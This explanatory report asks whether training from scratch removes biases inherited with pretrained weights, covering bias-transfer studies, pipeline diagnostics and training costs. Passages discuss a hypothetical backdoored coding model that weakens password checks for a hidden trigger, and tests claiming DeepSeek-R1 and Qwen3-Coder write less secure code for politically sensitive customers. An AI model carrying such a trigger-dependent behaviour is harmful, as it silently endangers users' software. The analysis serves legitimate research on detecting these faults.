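Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much new data it takes before the starting weights stop mattering. They started a larger network, ResNet-50, from three kinds of weights. One kind came from training the network to tell men from women, which made it about as gender-biased as a network can be. Another came from training on a more neutral task, such as spotting hats, and the third was random. They then fine-tuned all the layers on CelebA to recognise attributes such as earrings or bags under the eyes. Among people without the attribute, they compared how often the network detected it in women and in men.

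With 1,024 training pictures, the gender-trained start made the network more biased for four of the eleven attributes and made no difference for the other seven. The network was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was hard to see and closely tied to gender in the new data. The gap between the two pre-trained starts closed at around 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. With all 130,000 or so pictures, the random start ended at the same accuracy and bias as the others. It reduced bias only on smaller sets, where it also reduced accuracy.

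Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That fits the results for the randomly placed yellow squares, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the age-and-gender bias remained after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces. The two teams also gave their networks different tasks and measured bias differently.

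Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) also found that larger target datasets overwrite more of the gender associations in pre-trained models. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, they compared six popular models' internal representations of, say, a surfboard alone, a man with a surfboard and a woman with one. For each model, they ranked pairs of these representations by similarity before and after fine-tuning. Their bias transfer score is the correlation between the two rankings, so 1 means the order did not change and 0 means the old order does not predict the new one. The table gives their scores for pairs involving people, after fine-tuning on COCO (some 200,000 images) and on the much larger Open Images.

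| Starting model | Fine-tuned on COCO | Fine-tuned on Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo ResNet50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Five of the six scores are lower for Open Images. This evidence is rough because each score rests on few pairs and the two columns use different test pictures. A high score also doesn't prove harm, because the rankings include sensible associations. But the study also shows that another bias may replace an old one. Before fine-tuning, ResNet50's stereotyped link of men with cars and women with fashion was too weak to distinguish from chance (0.107). After fine-tuning on Open Images, the link was more than three times as strong (0.372) and clearly significant. The researchers trained no model from scratch, but discarding the old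 weights is unlikely to prevent a bias that appears during fine-tuning.

### When the bias is in the new data

If a bias helps a model fit the target data, the starting weights should in theory make no difference, as in the last row of the yellow-square table. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on real networks by tinting ImageNet pictures so that the tint predicted the label during training but not in the test. Pre-trained models were about as robust as models trained from scratch that had similar accuracy on the original data. When the test instead contained something new, such as upside-down pictures, the pre-trained models did clearly better. A developer who retrains from scratch on biased data therefore keeps the bias and loses some of the model's ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

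Training from scratch may not remove a bias that the training data encourages. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an image model with ImageNet weights. They found that one attention head, a component that helps decide which parts of a picture to use, focused on the text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. After they fine-tuned the whole model on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of the 123. They attribute this to the training data, in which the hospital's stamp helps to predict the disease, so nothing discouraged the model from using it. Training a new model on the same X-rays would encourage the same behaviour, though they didn't try it. It is also uncertain whether the head matters to the diagnosis. Disabling it changed 5% of the predictions, about equally often in images where it had focused on the text and in those where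 it hadn't. Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe that other heads carry the same information, but disabling the head would also have little effect if the model made little use of that information.

*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) found that, across five datasets, models trained from scratch relied slightly more on where things are in the picture than models fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, and were significantly less accurate. The paper measured reliance on position as a share of reliance on position and image content together, and the ImageNet weights scored about 0.2. The researchers suspect that pretrained models have trouble adjusting to the layout of new data. They trained each model only once, so the slight difference in bias could be chance. Some tasks also require position bias, such as reading the middle digit of a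 house number in one of the datasets. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training from scratch gives a less biased model.

### Why small datasets make a fresh start inaccurate

A network with random weights can't detect edges or textures. It must learn to do so from the same examples that teach it the task, and a few thousand examples are far too few to determine millions of weights. Many settings of the weights will fit the training pictures perfectly, but most will do badly on new ones. Training from pre-trained weights starts near settings that already work on photographs in general.

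Bruintjes and van Gemert's results show how badly training from scratch on little data can go. Their standard model reached 90.9% accuracy on house numbers but 12.9% on a set of flower pictures with 102 classes and only about 2,000 training images. Different settings raised the flower score to 60.7%. The main cause of the low score seems to have been a routine technique, randomly rotating and stretching the training pictures, which severely reduced accuracy on this dataset. So a team that trains from scratch on little data also has less room for ordinary mistakes.

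Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained models to recognise blond hair, using a small set of pictures they had edited so that nothing except hair colour gave away the answer. A pre-trained model needed only 64 of these to become both accurate and robust. Models trained from scratch on the edited pictures also avoided the bias, but remained much less accurate even with many more examples. (Choosing fine-tuning data in this way is a repair in its own right.)

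Pre-trained weights can also pass on gaps from their training data. Wang and Russakovsky pre-trained networks on one variety of a category, such as blond hair within "light hair", then fine-tuned them on 128 pictures that included another variety, such as brown. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these networks scored 0.124 lower on the second variety than networks whose pre-training had included it. A fresh start would not fill such a gap, because a randomly initialised network starts with no training on either variety.

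### Language models

Few tests on language models include a version trained from scratch. The clearest is in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), where Steed, Panda and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, to guess people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies and to flag toxic remarks among nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments. For each task, they trained it from its published weights and again from random weights, averaging the random-weight results over ten runs.

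The versions with and without pre-training had much the same biases. For example, the pre-trained model recognised surgeons more often when their biographies had used "he" than when they had used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns. Across the 28 occupations, the two versions' gender gaps had a correlation of 0.93. In the toxicity task, the correlation between their biases for 50 terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" was 0.64. The typical bias in that task fell modestly without pre-training, but the largest ones did not. Accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 80.4% on occupations and from 94.3% to 67.4% on toxicity. The toxicity filter without pre-training was therefore wrong on about a third of comments, which makes it hardly usable as a replacement.

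Steed and colleagues conclude that most of the bias came from the task data. However, one of their findings favours a fresh start. Changing how often certain groups appeared in the task data sometimes changed the behaviour of the model that started from random weights, but had little effect on the pre-trained one.

These results may not carry over to a chatbot, which learns most of what it knows in pre-training and may never see 400,000 labelled examples of a single task. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that gender biases in pre-trained language models carried over almost unchanged when researchers gave the models tasks through written instructions (correlations of 0.97 or more). It also found that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, made little difference. This is good evidence that the bias was present before fine-tuning, but a new model pre-trained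 on similar text might well have the same bias.

Testing that would require pre-training a language model again, which few researchers have done, probably because of the expense. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies the origins of human-like reasoning errors in language models, varied the random seed of the fine-tuning stage instead. Bias scores changed moderately from seed to seed, but their averages closely followed the scores of the original fine-tuned model. Even a full new run would not start from a completely neutral model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights already favour some outputs over others, and that a weak trace of this pattern is still detectable after training.

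Finance researchers have trained language models from scratch to keep out information about the events the models are used to predict. A model trained on reports of a company's collapse can't fairly test whether earlier news predicted it, and nobody can be sure that fine-tuning has removed that knowledge. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two small models only on text published before 2000, then updated them year by year, so each later version inherits weights whose history is known. They used the models to predict next-day share returns from news between 2008 and 2023. After allowing for risk, the resulting portfolios did about as well as ones based on Llama 3.1, a far larger model trained on text from most of that period. He, Lv and colleagues infer that knowledge of the future gave Llama little advantage in this task.

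Here the fresh start removed the fault because the researchers changed the data along with the weights. A modern model still had some influence on the result, because they used a quality filter released in 2024 to choose which old texts to keep. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), introduces versions that can follow instructions and proposes comparing them with Qwen and Llama models of similar size to estimate how much the Qwen and Llama models gain from hindsight. The paper acknowledges that restricting the training text makes its own models weaker. It recommends them for measuring the bias in other models and does not claim that they match the best ones.

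## How to tell a fault in the weights from a fault in one's own pipeline

A developer whose model misbehaves usually can't tell from the output where the fault came from. The company whose reference letters praise men for brilliance may have inherited that tendency with the weights, taught it to the model through its own sample letters, or caused it with a careless sentence in the instructions that accompany every request. Discarding the weights helps only if the model inherited the tendency. To find out, the company can change one thing at a time, beginning with whatever costs least:

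1. Reproduce the fault. Run the same inputs through the finished model many times on a machine the company controls, and record the exact weights, instructions and settings. If the fault appears only on the live service, the serving software probably causes it.
2. Test the untouched starting weights on the same inputs. If they show the fault as strongly as the finished model does, fine-tuning didn't create it. A clean result proves less, for reasons that come up below.
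3. Repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds. The spread between runs shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
4. Swap the weights and hold the pipeline fixed. Fine-tune another model of similar size on the same letters with the same code, and see whether the fault goes away.
5. Swap the pipeline and hold the weights fixed. Fine-tune the original weights on other letters, or with other code, and see whether the fault stays.

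The checks on existing models take hours or days, and the other checks need new fine-tuning runs. Testing the starting weights can be awkward because many pre-trained models have not been trained to follow requests. The company may have to give such a model the opening of a letter to continue.

### Faults outside the weights

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline entirely to three bugs in the software that runs the models for customers.

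One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so some English questions got answers with Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The third bug, in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

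If a developer had fine-tuned a Chinese open model and seen stray Chinese characters in its English answers, retraining would not have removed them, though the developer would very likely have blamed the starting weights.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. It came and went with unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. So a developer should repeat the reproduction test many times, on both the live service and a private machine.

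A model's instructions can cause much worse behaviour than a few stray characters can. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced this to a code change, live for 16 hours, that had added outdated instructions to the ones Grok normally received. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model. xAI had an interest in that explanation, which is also incomplete, because other weights might have reacted more mildly to the same instructions. But xAI responded by deleting the code, which retraining would have left in place.

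### A worked example of the two swaps

Suppose the company can reproduce its fault on a private machine and swaps both the weights and the pipeline. It scores each model by taking the share of men's letters that mention brilliance and subtracting the share of women's. It fine-tunes the inherited weights and some alternative weights under two pipelines, P and Q, with three seeds for each combination. The scores below are invented averages over the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds.

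| | Pipeline P | Pipeline Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Alternative weights | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.19 | |

The effect of the weights is the difference between the row averages, and the effect of the pipeline is the difference between the column averages:

weights effect = 0.29 − 0.11 = 0.18

pipeline effect = 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02

Each cell averages three runs, so its standard error (the typical distance between such an average and the true value) is 0.03/√3, or about 0.017. Each effect is half the sum of two cells minus half the sum of the other two, which gives

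standard error of an effect = ½ · √(4 × 0.017²) ≈ 0.017

The weights effect is therefore more than ten standard errors from zero, while the pipeline effect is only about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. Allowing for the small number of runs, the 95% range is 0.14 to 0.22 for the weights effect and −0.02 to 0.06 for the pipeline effect.

However, the company should not expect new weights to remove the whole gap. An average gap of 0.11 remains with the alternative weights, and something common to all four cells must explain it. Both pipelines may use some of the same sample letters, or both models may have learned the stereotype from similar web text.

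The averages can also mislead when the fault depends on a combination of weights and pipeline. Suppose the inherited weights had scored 0.10 under pipeline Q instead of 0.28. The weights effect would then be 0.09 and the pipeline effect 0.11, as if each caused about half the fault. But the large gap would appear only when the inherited weights were used with pipeline P. Changing either one would remove it, so the company should change the pipeline, which is cheaper.

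### Two models that traded training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky ran an experiment of this kind in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two models whose fine-tuning data are public. To follow requests, OLMo-7B is normally trained on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning, with three seeds for each combination, making 12 runs in total.

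They then tested every model for 32 cognitive biases, reasoning errors that psychologists find in people. Most tests compare the model's answers to two versions of a question. In one test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, and the biased version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If the irrelevant number raises the answer, the score is positive. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and a negative score means a bias opposite to the expected one. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each, and the researchers treated scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

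Some scores depended heavily on the seed. OLMo, fine-tuned on its own data with three different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Anyone who had trained it only once could have drawn opposite conclusions about this bias, depending on the seed.

The clearest results are for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. These are the average scores on logically valid arguments:

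| Starting model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The same calculation gives an effect of about 0.3 for the starting model and less than 0.01 for the data. Yet before fine-tuning, OLMo had scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, both within the range the researchers treat as zero. A clean result from the starting weights is therefore weak evidence. A developer who tested only those weights would have found no bias in either model, even though the choice between them would largely decide the bias after fine-tuning.

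The endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue things because one owns them, was an exception. OLMo scored −0.55 on it after training on its own data and −0.15 after training on Flan, so the data mattered.

To summarise all the biases together, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points grouped better by starting model or by data. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model it is

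s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The overall score is the average of s, which approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and is about 0 when the grouping means nothing.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
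|---|---|---|
| By starting model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The second column comes from a more detailed version of the analysis, which gives each bias 200 scores, one for each test scenario. Grouping by starting model beat at least 95% of random shuffles in both versions, but grouping by data did so only in the detailed one. The researchers also used an algorithm to split the models into two groups without any information about their history, and the groups matched the starting models with two exceptions.

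Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pre-training. Their ranking of the two causes, starting weights and data, is convincing, but their score of 0.104 is low on a scale that goes up to 1. Models with different starting weights were on average 12% farther apart than models with the same starting weights, while models trained on different data were 4% farther apart than models trained on the same data. Much of the variation between models therefore followed neither the starting weights nor the data.

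The design also has limits that matter to anyone thinking of replacing weights:

- The researchers trained adapters and left the original weights unchanged, which probably favours inheritance. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. With these shortcuts T5 scored 0.10 on belief bias after training on its own data, whereas the published, fully fine-tuned version scores 0.50. Across all the biases, the correlation between the published models' scores and the averages of the new runs was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which is only a moderate match.
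- OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in weights, and the researchers kept each model's usual training settings. What looks like an effect of the weights may partly be an effect of these.
- They chose this pair because the published fine-tuned versions had opposite biases in some tests, including the belief test above. Other pairs may differ less.
- They pre-trained nothing from scratch, because of the cost. So the experiment can't show whether a second OLMo, pre-trained on the same text, would have the same biases.

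Six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned, three from Llama 2 and three from Mistral, gave similar results (0.096 by starting model and 0.014 by data). This partly addresses the worry about adapters. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible division would arise by chance one time in ten.

Swapping also takes computing time. Fine-tuning on four graphics processors took five days for OLMo and ten for T5. If every run took that long, the 12 runs used 8,640 processor-hours in total. A company investigating one fault in one model could use much less, but it would still need several runs per combination.

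### What a run from scratch can show

Training from scratch is the most thorough way to swap the weights, because the new model starts with nothing learned. Salman and colleagues could use it as a clean test because their image classifiers learned the whole task from the new pictures. A language model can't learn English from a few thousand reference letters, so the company would have to pre-train it on a large body of text first. Unless the company had the original maker's text, it would be changing the data as well as the weights.

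If the new model still favours men, the old weights alone can't be the cause, because the new model never had them. The company should check whatever the two models share, such as the sample letters, the instructions and the scoring program. The old weights may still have had the same bias as the letters, and either could have been enough to produce it.

If the gap disappears, the old weights are the likely cause, but the new run also used different pre-training text and a different seed, and seeds can change social biases as well as reasoning errors. The gap could also disappear because the new model is less capable. Steed and colleagues' toxicity filter became far less accurate without pre-training, and a model that writes clumsy letters for everyone may not call anyone brilliant. To rule these explanations out, the company would need several new models about as capable as the old one,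 which few companies could afford.

A backdoor with an unknown trigger is harder to diagnose, because the developer can't see whether re-training removed it. The coding model that weakens password checks for one project name would pass the same tests before and after re-training, whether or not the backdoor had come back through the data. Unless a search finds the trigger, re-training may be a sensible precaution, but it can't show whether the fault was in the old weights or in the developer's own pipeline.

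### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The best-known attempt to find a fault of this kind in published weights concerns DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

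Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of a one-line instruction. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had nothing to do with the tasks. The researchers sent every combination to the model five times, 30,250 requests in all, and another language model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The share of vulnerable answers was 19% with the plain instruction and 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet.

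CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter in DeepSeek's app or online service can't explain the results. This argument is most persuasive for the refusals CrowdStrike found. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after writing out a detailed plan for the task. With no outside filter present, the refusals must come from the weights.

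The evidence on security is weaker. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the difference between two vulnerability rates has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. The 8.2-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one addition. But it tested 120, and even if all of them were harmless, the worst would often look about that bad. This calculation is rough because it treats five answers to the same task as independent. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Similar results across several related subjects are harder to attribute to chance, but CrowdStrike gives a vulnerability rate for only one of the 120 additions.

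The grader is another possible source of error. One person checked it on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference between two groups of answers, but a grader that reacted to the word "Uyghur" in the code could show a difference where none exists.

The model may write worse code for any customer that its training data describe in hostile terms, not just for Beijing's opponents. In September 2025 The Decoder gave higher figures from CrowdStrike's tests, with flaws in about 23% of ordinary answers and more than 42% in the worst case. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported nearly twice the usual number of flaws in code for Islamic State, which has many enemies besides China.

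CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have accidentally linked certain names with bad behaviour in general.

CrowdStrike also tested something close to a weight swap. It found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama weights on R1's answers. If the pattern is real, a model can apparently acquire it from R1's answers without having any of R1's weights, so a developer who discarded R1 and trained a new model on its answers might get the fault back. CrowdStrike doesn't report a test of the same Llama weights without that training, which would have made the comparison much more informative.

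### A failed replication, and the effect of wording

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted by gersonkroiz, a participant in the AI safety research programme MATS, describes four attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. One followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five answers each. Another used the same approach but asked the grader yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. A third tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. The last used 282 tasks from an established security benchmark and graded the code with a program that scans for known flaws, rather than with a language model. None found a noticeable difference.

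The replication's null result is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it seems. If the true rates are 19% and 27.2%, a comparison with 100 answers on each side would usually miss the difference, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 410 on each side. The replication's grader also marked about 85% of the answers as vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike's article omits many details of the method. However, the benchmark test, which was larger and avoided the grader problem, also found no effect.

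Other research suggests that changes in wording can affect the security of a model's code without any political cause. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that particular parts of a sentence, and their position in the prompt, significantly change how often open models write insecure code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the American company OpenAI, descriptions of different users and scanned 16,117 of its answers. The scanner reported 48 security issues for the neutral description and between 34 and 71 for the others, with no systematic pattern. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, slightly more than the relative increase that CrowdStrike found for Tibet. A test of a suspected trigger therefore needs to compare it with many harmless additions, not just a single plain prompt.

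### Later tests of Chinese coding models

The American consultancy Booz Allen used several such harmless additions, including a football fan club and a local restaurant, when it tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities when it was told the code was for a US government agency. Two other Chinese models produced 20% and 5% more, the fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 18% fewer. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five. The results vary so much among the Chinese models that a model's nationality is a poor guide to how it will behave.

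The 130% is hard to interpret. Booz Allen planned to test 2,160 combinations of five models, eight tasks, 27 versions of the instruction and two languages. Because the models refused so many requests, it could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. It repeated the most important tests up to 15 times, so many other combinations must have had few scored runs or none. Refusals can also distort a comparison, because the tasks a model accepts for one customer may be easier than those it accepts for another. In some tests, the descriptions of the user differed in more than nationality. The American description included military security standards and rigorous code review, while the neutral one had no reference to security.

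Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are deliberate and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still says the largest risks most likely come from the models' weights and the rules that guide their answers, and it recommends banning Chinese models from US government work. Its experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data or later training, because it compared finished models from different companies, and those models differ in almost everything. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it offers the government its expertise in evaluating such models.

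Hirundo, a company that sells altered versions of Chinese models, makes the stronger claim that it has proved the weakness in Qwen3-Coder is in the weights (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The company had the model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name, and attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the share of apps in which one user could read the others' secrets was 28% higher. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, repeated the tests, and reports that the gaps had disappeared.

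This is the right kind of experiment, because it changes the weights and holds the prompts, settings and tests fixed. Running real attacks on the apps is also better than asking a language model to grade them. But the percentages are relative, so the strength of the evidence depends on the underlying rates. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, 19% more would mean 59.5% of the American contractor's. With 190 apps for each customer, that difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. All the gaps also come from one kind of app.

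A gap that small could easily disappear in a second round of tests even if the alteration had done nothing. The experiment would have been more convincing if Hirundo had also tested a version of the model altered to the same extent for some unrelated purpose. If the gap had survived in that version, the case for blaming political training would be much stronger. For now this is a vendor's claim about a fault that its own product removes, though it is consistent with Booz Allen's finding that Qwen3-Coder does worse for American government or defence customers.

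None of these companies reports comparing a coding model with the pre-trained weights it started from. Their results therefore show at most that the behaviour is somewhere in the finished weights, and a developer can't tell whether to go back to an earlier version of the model or discard everything. For most users, the more urgent problem is probably the 19% of R1's answers that were vulnerable without any trigger. Thorough security testing of everything the model writes would address those flaws, as well as any that depend on the customer, without requiring a new model.

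## What training from scratch costs in computing, data and skill

The computing for a new model can cost from about a dollar to many millions of dollars, depending mostly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. The prices developers quote usually cover only the final run. Developers who have published fuller accounts used several times as much computing on trials as on the final run. An organisation that can afford the computing also needs people who know how to train a model.

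### The arithmetic of a single run

A simple rule estimates the computing needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training run, and an operation is one multiplication or addition. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, so each token takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more.

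Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the rule to a model with 4 billion weights and 320 billion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

The estimate assumes that the developer rents NVIDIA A100 GPUs at $1.50 an hour each. An A100 can do at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but GPUs spend much of a training run waiting for data, so the estimate assumes 40% of that speed. One GPU-hour provides about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the run takes about 17,000 GPU-hours and costs about $26,000. On 64 GPUs it would take eleven days. A team that reached only 20% of the top speed would pay twice as much.

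The rule multiplies the number of weights by the amount of training data, so a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much data, needs a hundred times the computing.

The rule leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, but it is close enough for planning. For a Swiss model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10²⁴.

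Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the model is split into sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N counts only the weights used for a given token. Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee, has 400 billion weights but uses 13 billion for each token. By the rule, it needed about a fifth as much computing as Apertus.

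### Four models and their bills

| Model | Active weights per token | Training tokens | Operations by the rule | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²² | 22,514 GPU-hours, $6,890 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 56 days on 1,024 processors, $2.75 million |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 days on 2,048 processors, $20 million for a programme of four models |
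| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 6 million GPU-hours |

The sums in the last column cover different things, so they don't show which team got the best price.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained *Puro-2B* on RTX 5090s, graphics cards that NVIDIA sells for gaming. Their figures work out at about 31 cents per GPU-hour, a fifth of the A100 price above. The final run took 17.6 days, on 24 cards at first and 96 later. Its two phases used 22,514 GPU-hours, which excludes the smaller experiments the team ran to choose its data. The model comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, on their 15 benchmarks. Using the same accounting, they estimate that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B cost over $1.5 million, partly because it is larger and was trained on more text.

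The figure in *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is broader. It covers the whole period from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, and is based on a price of $2 an hour for each H100 processor. About 47 of the 56 days went on pre-training and related stages, and nine on post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Crashes and other interruptions raised pre-training to about 977,000 GPU-hours, a quarter more than the roughly 780,000 it would have taken at the reported full speed.

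*Apertus* calls its figure of 6 million GPU-hours an underestimate because it omits failures, downtime and early performance problems. The report also estimates that a team with everything already working could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 50% more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two totals would cost $12 million and $18 million, though the Swiss team used a public supercomputer and didn't pay cloud prices.

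Arcee's $20 million is the only one of these sums that includes staff costs. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, it covers computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. VentureBeat attributes the whole amount to a single 33-day run, which overstates the run's cost and leaves out the preparation for it. The 33 days cover only pre-training.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

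*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million GPU-hours to build. The family has 7-billion and 32-billion-weight models, each in an ordinary and a reasoning version. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and development took the rest, 82.2% of the total. At $2 an hour, the final runs would have cost about $3 million and the whole project about $16.7 million. The total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours spent generating training data on a different type of processor.

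The team used most of the trials to find out how large each correction to the weights should be, how much mathematics, code and ordinary web text to include, and whether a proposed change to the method helped. Some runs failed. Development took 68.5% of the computing in pre-training, where the final run is very large, and 97.5% in the next stage, where the team tried many mixtures of high-quality data before choosing one. It took more than 91% in every stage of post-training.

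Final runs also use a minority of the computing in other projects. Denain and Wu, cited by Morrison and colleagues, estimate from financial disclosures that final runs account for only 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Final runs used less than 4% of the computing in those logs, design and tuning 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%.

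The Moshi study also shows that the ratio of total computing to final-run computing depends heavily on whether the model's design is new. For its main speech model, which had a new design, Kyutai used about 40 times as much computing in total as in the final run. For the fairly standard language model inside it, the ratio was about 6.5. A team that re-trains as a defence doesn't need a new design, so 6.5 is the better guide. The corresponding figure for the Olmo 3 family is 5.6.

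A team can save more by following a published recipe. The Allen Institute has published Olmo 3's data, code, settings, training logs and intermediate versions, so another team could skip most of the experiments on model design and data mixtures. It would still have to test its own hardware and software, evaluate the results and pay for runs that fail. It would probably also have to repeat some of the tuning in post-training, because the best settings depend on the pre-trained model. For one stage, Ettinger and colleagues tried four settings for how much each training step changes the model. Each trial used 256 processors for 36 hours, and the four together would cost about $74,000 at their price.

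The $2.75 million for the developers' 32-billion-weight model is roughly what an experienced team would pay to follow their recipe if little went wrong. The developers had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, so they could apply it to the larger one quickly.

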